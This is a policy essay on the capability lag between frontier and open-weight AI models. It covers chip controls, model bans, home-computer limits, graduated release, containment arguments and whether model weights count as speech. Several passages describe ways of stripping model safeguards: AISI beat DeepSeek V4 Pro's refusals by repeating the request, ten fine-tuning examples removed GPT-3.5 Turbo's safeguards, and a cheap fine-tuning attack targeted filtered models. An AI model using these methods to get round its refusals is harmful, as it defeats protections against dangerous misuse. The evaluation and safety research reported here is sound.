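The rule can still affect hobbyists by slowing the companies that train models for them. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, or about 40 percent of its maximum, 760 of them perform about 10²⁵ a year. Training the largest Chinese model that ChinaTalk had found by October would take them two years. A developer could rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres, but spreading one training run across them is hard.

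VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, originally due in November, is behind schedule and that the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the company's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. The average lag is r + s/2, so doubling the time between releases (s) from six months to twelve adds three months to it, even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release (r) as before. The effect on hobbyists would be smaller if other companies released good models in between.

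These delays may not last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers can make up for scarce chips with more efficient algorithms and designs, as DeepSeek did. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but that the switch to Chinese chips could make China's industry harder to restrict later. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on that switch. Paul Triolo, a consultant, called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can stay reliable through a long training run.

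Smuggling is another problem. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or six to eight times the new threshold.

American companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. Chan expects these efforts to affect minor releases sooner than the chip rule will, because developers use distillation mostly in the later stages of training. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation.

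### Proposed bans on particular models

In July 2026 the White House favoured banning specific Chinese models over banning all of them, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The listing would have required American companies to get a licence to use those developers' models. The Treasury Secretary also threatened sanctions over distillation.

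On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. It found that American companies already use them widely, often in ways that are hard to track. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the proposed bans, which cover government systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek's technology from civilian federal agencies, but the administration had not restricted Chinese models more widely. It was considering a milder plan to make companies disclose which Chinese models they use, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

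These proposals would do little to lengthen the hobbyist's lag. A hobbyist in another country could still download the models, and so could most Americans unless the government also made download sites block them. The proposals mainly aim to keep American institutions from depending on China, a situation the committees compare to American phone companies' earlier reliance on Huawei equipment. China's government has more power over new releases than the American government does. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing's draft export controls make clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so.

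### Limits on home computers

If people could train dangerous models at home, controlling data centres would not be enough. In 2026 this possibility led to a long argument about Plan A, a proposal that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, and would track all AI chips so that neither could cheat.

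Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, much as makers and sellers of controlled medicines do now. Phones and home computers would at first be exempt because they are bad at training models. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. The largest training run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

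The exemption could end if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, according to the essay. Governments might then limit total production and let manufacturers trade permits, or have them redesign consumer chips so that the chips can't train AI.

Many of the blog's readers objected. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who builds home computers from old server parts, feared that a fixed limit would eventually cover ordinary machines. The computer export controls of the 1990s had this problem. Others doubted that regulators could separate AI chips from the rest, since AI and computer graphics use much the same arithmetic, and expected manufacturers to design chips that fell just under any limit. Supporters replied that chips built for AI are much better at AI work, and that laws often draw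 arbitrary lines. One person looked into renting out a gaming card for AI training and found that it would earn only a few dollars a month, hardly more than the electricity would cost.

Plan A would probably affect some hobbyists much sooner than the mid-2030s. Owners of data-centre chips would need government permission to resell them, and the cheapest good home system in 2026 uses a second-hand data-centre card that costs about $700. The plan would also ban training new open-weight models after 2030. Companies would have to publish their research instead, so that others with enough chips could train comparable models. That would help a medium-sized country but not a hobbyist with one graphics card.

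Privacy is a more serious objection. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, a former government adviser on chip controls, writes that he spent months looking for a way to block only the most dangerous uses of a chip while keeping other uses private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A would limit fully private AI use by consumers to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, or one chip for every 10,000 people if a billion people shared them. Because the plan would also ban new open-weight models, which people could run at home, almost all other AI use would have to happen on computers that governments could monitor. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work without the ban and with much more private use.

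Limits on training also don't affect models that people have already downloaded. If Byrnes is right that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI, a single published or leaked model could make a limit on new hardware pointless.

### Delay and prepare

AISI largely accepts the lag as it is and wants defenders to use the time. It repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should get basic security right and use AI to defend themselves. Following this advice requires no new law and is useful even if a dangerous open-weight model never appears.

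AISI thinks the end of the window matters because a developer loses most of its safeguards when it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can usually reverse this training cheaply. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

The main problem with this approach is the size of N. Large companies with security teams may be able to do a lot in four months, but volunteers who maintain a small program in their spare time may not. Early access also goes mostly to organisations that were already the best protected. Giving small maintainers earlier access would reduce A, but it would also increase the risk of a leak like the one that happened when Meta sent LLaMA to many researchers.

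Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues against spending political effort now on a ban on open-weight models. The best open-weight models have been about six months behind the closed ones for several years, so closed models should give some warning. Governments also tend to react strongly once something bad has happened. The essay predicts that criminals will cause billions of dollars in damage with open-weight models, and that governments will ban such models long before the damage becomes catastrophic.

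The same essay applies this argument to biological attacks, though less confidently. Most such attacks have killed nobody, and AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. The first deadly attack using AI would therefore kill few people, and would alarm governments. But the essay also says that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a large attack might come without a small one first.

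A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times takes about nine doublings. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI doubles attackers' effectiveness every month and that someone attempts an attack once every two years on average. The chance of no attempt during those nine months is

e^(−9/24) ≈ 0.69

In this example, governments would more likely than not get no warning from a small attack. According to the essay, AI is likely to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would improve the odds of a warning. But even a quick ban would apply only to future models, and the one used in the first attack would still be on people's computers.

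### Openness and resilience

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 prompted American technology companies to publicly defend open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Their letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has well over a hundred signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. It concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models that they can study and adapt. It also warns that if everyone depends on a few closed models, one breach or failure could affect them all.

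The government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June made this last point more convincing. At a summit that month, French President Macron warned that countries building on American AI would suffer if the United States could turn it off overnight, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

Both sides have money at stake. The Decoder notes that most of the letter's signatories have business interests in open-weight models. OpenAI, which signed the letter, and Anthropic, which did not, both compete with those models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, fear rules that, in the name of safety, protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei says Anthropic has never wanted a ban on open-weight models. He proposes chip controls, action against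 large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect attempts to keep AI in a few hands to fail as training gets cheaper, and to leave society more fragile in the meantime. They also doubt that a model can reliably recognise misuse. When a user requests a persuasive email, the model can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud in the messages it delivers. They therefore want most defences to be outside the model.

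Publishing a frontier model's weights gives defenders access immediately, so A is zero, but L is zero as well. The condition L > A + N then fails if defenders need any time at all. Supporters of openness must therefore argue that defenders can limit the damage and recover from it without being ready in advance. This is plausible for fraud and many kinds of hacking, but much less plausible for a contagious virus, because deaths cannot be undone the way lost data can be restored from a backup.

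So far, most open-weight releases have trailed the best closed models. An open model that is six months behind gives little new ability to well-funded attackers who already have something better, but it can help defenders, especially those who couldn't get or afford the closed model.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative move risks elsewhere instead of reducing them, because people turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools or providers in other countries, where nobody can monitor what they do. As evidence, Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 security managers, 69 percent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. The survey shows that some employees get around workplace bans, but not that dangerous misuse increases when governments restrict models.

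Gomes also points out that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. In one experiment, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples removed its safeguards for less than 20 cents. The comparison is fair, but only the developer of a closed model can block such fine-tuning after learning of the method.

Gomes would rather let weights circulate and put the controls into chips. A chip could record what kind of work it does and limit large jobs that its owner has not declared. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance. This would leave downloads unrestricted, but it raises the same objections as controlling home computers, and older chips would not have the controls.

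### Graduated release

Some proposals would let developers publish most weights and hold back only the dangerous ones. Just Security recommends deciding model by model, because export controls on open models would force developers to check everyone's identity, defeating the purpose of openness. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose tiers in which a developer may release a model more openly only after showing it is safe enough. AISI favours combining several partial safeguards in training, testing and release, and acknowledges that no current method guarantees safety.

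The European Union's AI Act already has tiers based on the amount of computing used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Gomes argues that this misses many models that people can run at home. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, a 27-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold only after training on

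10²⁵ / (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10¹³ tokens

or about 60 trillion. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards takes so little computing that it usually falls below the Act's limits too. Tiers based on tests of what a model can do would catch more of these cases, but someone would have to repeat the tests whenever people found a better way to use the model.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering caused no apparent loss of other abilities, and the models remained resistant to attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. Safeguards added after training were more than ten times easier to remove.

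The result is encouraging, but the attack would not have been expensive. Fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 can do that in under nine hours, for a total rental cost of about $24. An attacker would have more difficulty collecting that much specialised text. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering may work less well against hacking, because the skills needed to attack software overlap with those needed to write and repair it.

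Graduated release also works only if every leading developer follows the strictest rule. If nine companies hold back a dangerous model, hobbyists have to wait only until a tenth publishes an equivalent one.

### The lag each position needs

The positions need very different lags, so a single measurement can support one and leave another untouched.

| Position | Lag it needs | Finding that would defeat it |
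|---|---|---|
| Control at the source | Years, or long enough to build lasting defences | Someone trains a dangerous model on a few hundred chips |
| Limits on home computers | About a decade, until home machines could matter for training | A dangerous model that runs on computers people already own |
| Delay and prepare | Longer than A + N, so months for many software flaws | The most important repairs regularly take longer than the lag |
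| Waiting for a small attack | Longer than the time from the first attack to an effective response | The first serious attack is already a catastrophe |
| Openness and resilience | None | One person can do damage that no defence can limit or repair |
| Graduated release | Long enough to test each model, so weeks or months | People can cheaply restore what developers removed, or tests miss the danger |

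The current evidence most weakens the argument for preparation, because software repairs appear slow in the ledger. It also weakens the argument that chip controls alone can hold back a capability for years, because the training needed to match an existing model has fallen quickly. None of the findings listed in the table as defeating an argument has yet occurred in full.

### Bostrom, Suleyman and the case for containment

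In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials. Governments could not have deterred everyone, and a few people who wanted mass destruction would have been enough to cause it.

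Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventing individuals and states from causing it. He does not claim to know it is true.

The number of people with access is central to the argument. If each of n people has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

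1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each user has a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the yearly risk is 0.01 percent with a thousand approved users, about 10 percent with a million hobbyists and over 99.99 percent with a hundred million. For a capability like this, a delay of a few months or years only postpones the disaster, unless people use the time to build a defence or make the restriction permanent.

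Bostrom considers what it would take to prevent this, including constant surveillance of everyone, and acknowledges that such a system could enable tyranny. Critics think tyranny is a more certain danger than the black ball. They also point out that even centuries without a black ball couldn't disprove the hypothesis, so it could justify almost any restriction. A narrower reply is that p depends on skill, materials and the risk of being caught, as well as on information. In the 2025 laboratory trial, about 95 percent of the beginners with AI failed to complete the core tasks.

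Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, reaches a similar dilemma in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. By containment he means the ability to control, limit or if necessary shut down a technology at any stage, which is broader than keeping a capability within an approved group. He argues that useful technologies have nearly always become cheap and spread widely, with nuclear weapons as a partial exception. He warns that uncontained AI and biotechnology could lead to catastrophe, but that the surveillance needed to contain them could lead to dictatorship. He still concludes that containment must be possible, and proposes ten kinds of measure, including safety research, audits, treaties, and control of chips as a way to gain time.

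Critics often reply that Suleyman's history is stronger evidence against containment than his proposals are for it. But that history also includes long delays in the spread of technologies that needed rare equipment or materials, and controls don't have to be permanent to gain time. His case is strongest for chips and large training runs, because few companies can supply the chips or carry out the runs, and weakest for model weights that someone has already published.

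### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a licensing rule for weights would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Opponents of such rules often cite *Bernstein*, in which judges treated encryption source code as speech.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the precedent does not extend to weights. Programmers can read source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that even experts can't interpret, and people use them mainly to make a computer do something.

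On this view, model weights are not speech merely because someone could learn from them. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works. If that made the padlock speech, almost every object would count as speech.

Even when code is speech, the government can sometimes restrict it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that the First Amendment protected a program for unlocking DVDs. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

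Rozenshtein allowed for exceptions, such as when someone publishes weights as a political protest, or when a restriction stops people from using a model at all, much as a ban on selling a video game would. He considered the second problem minor because most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That argument was more convincing in 2024, before the June 2026 directive showed that the government can cut off a hosted model too. It is also a weak answer for people who want to use a model without a company reading what they write.

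In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. American courts already require such protections when officials license speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and go to court to enforce a ban. If judges applied the same standard to weights, a regulator that wanted to hold a model back until defenders were ready would have to show that the model was dangerous, possibly within weeks. A single laboratory trial of what beginners can do with a model has taken more than a year to prepare and run.
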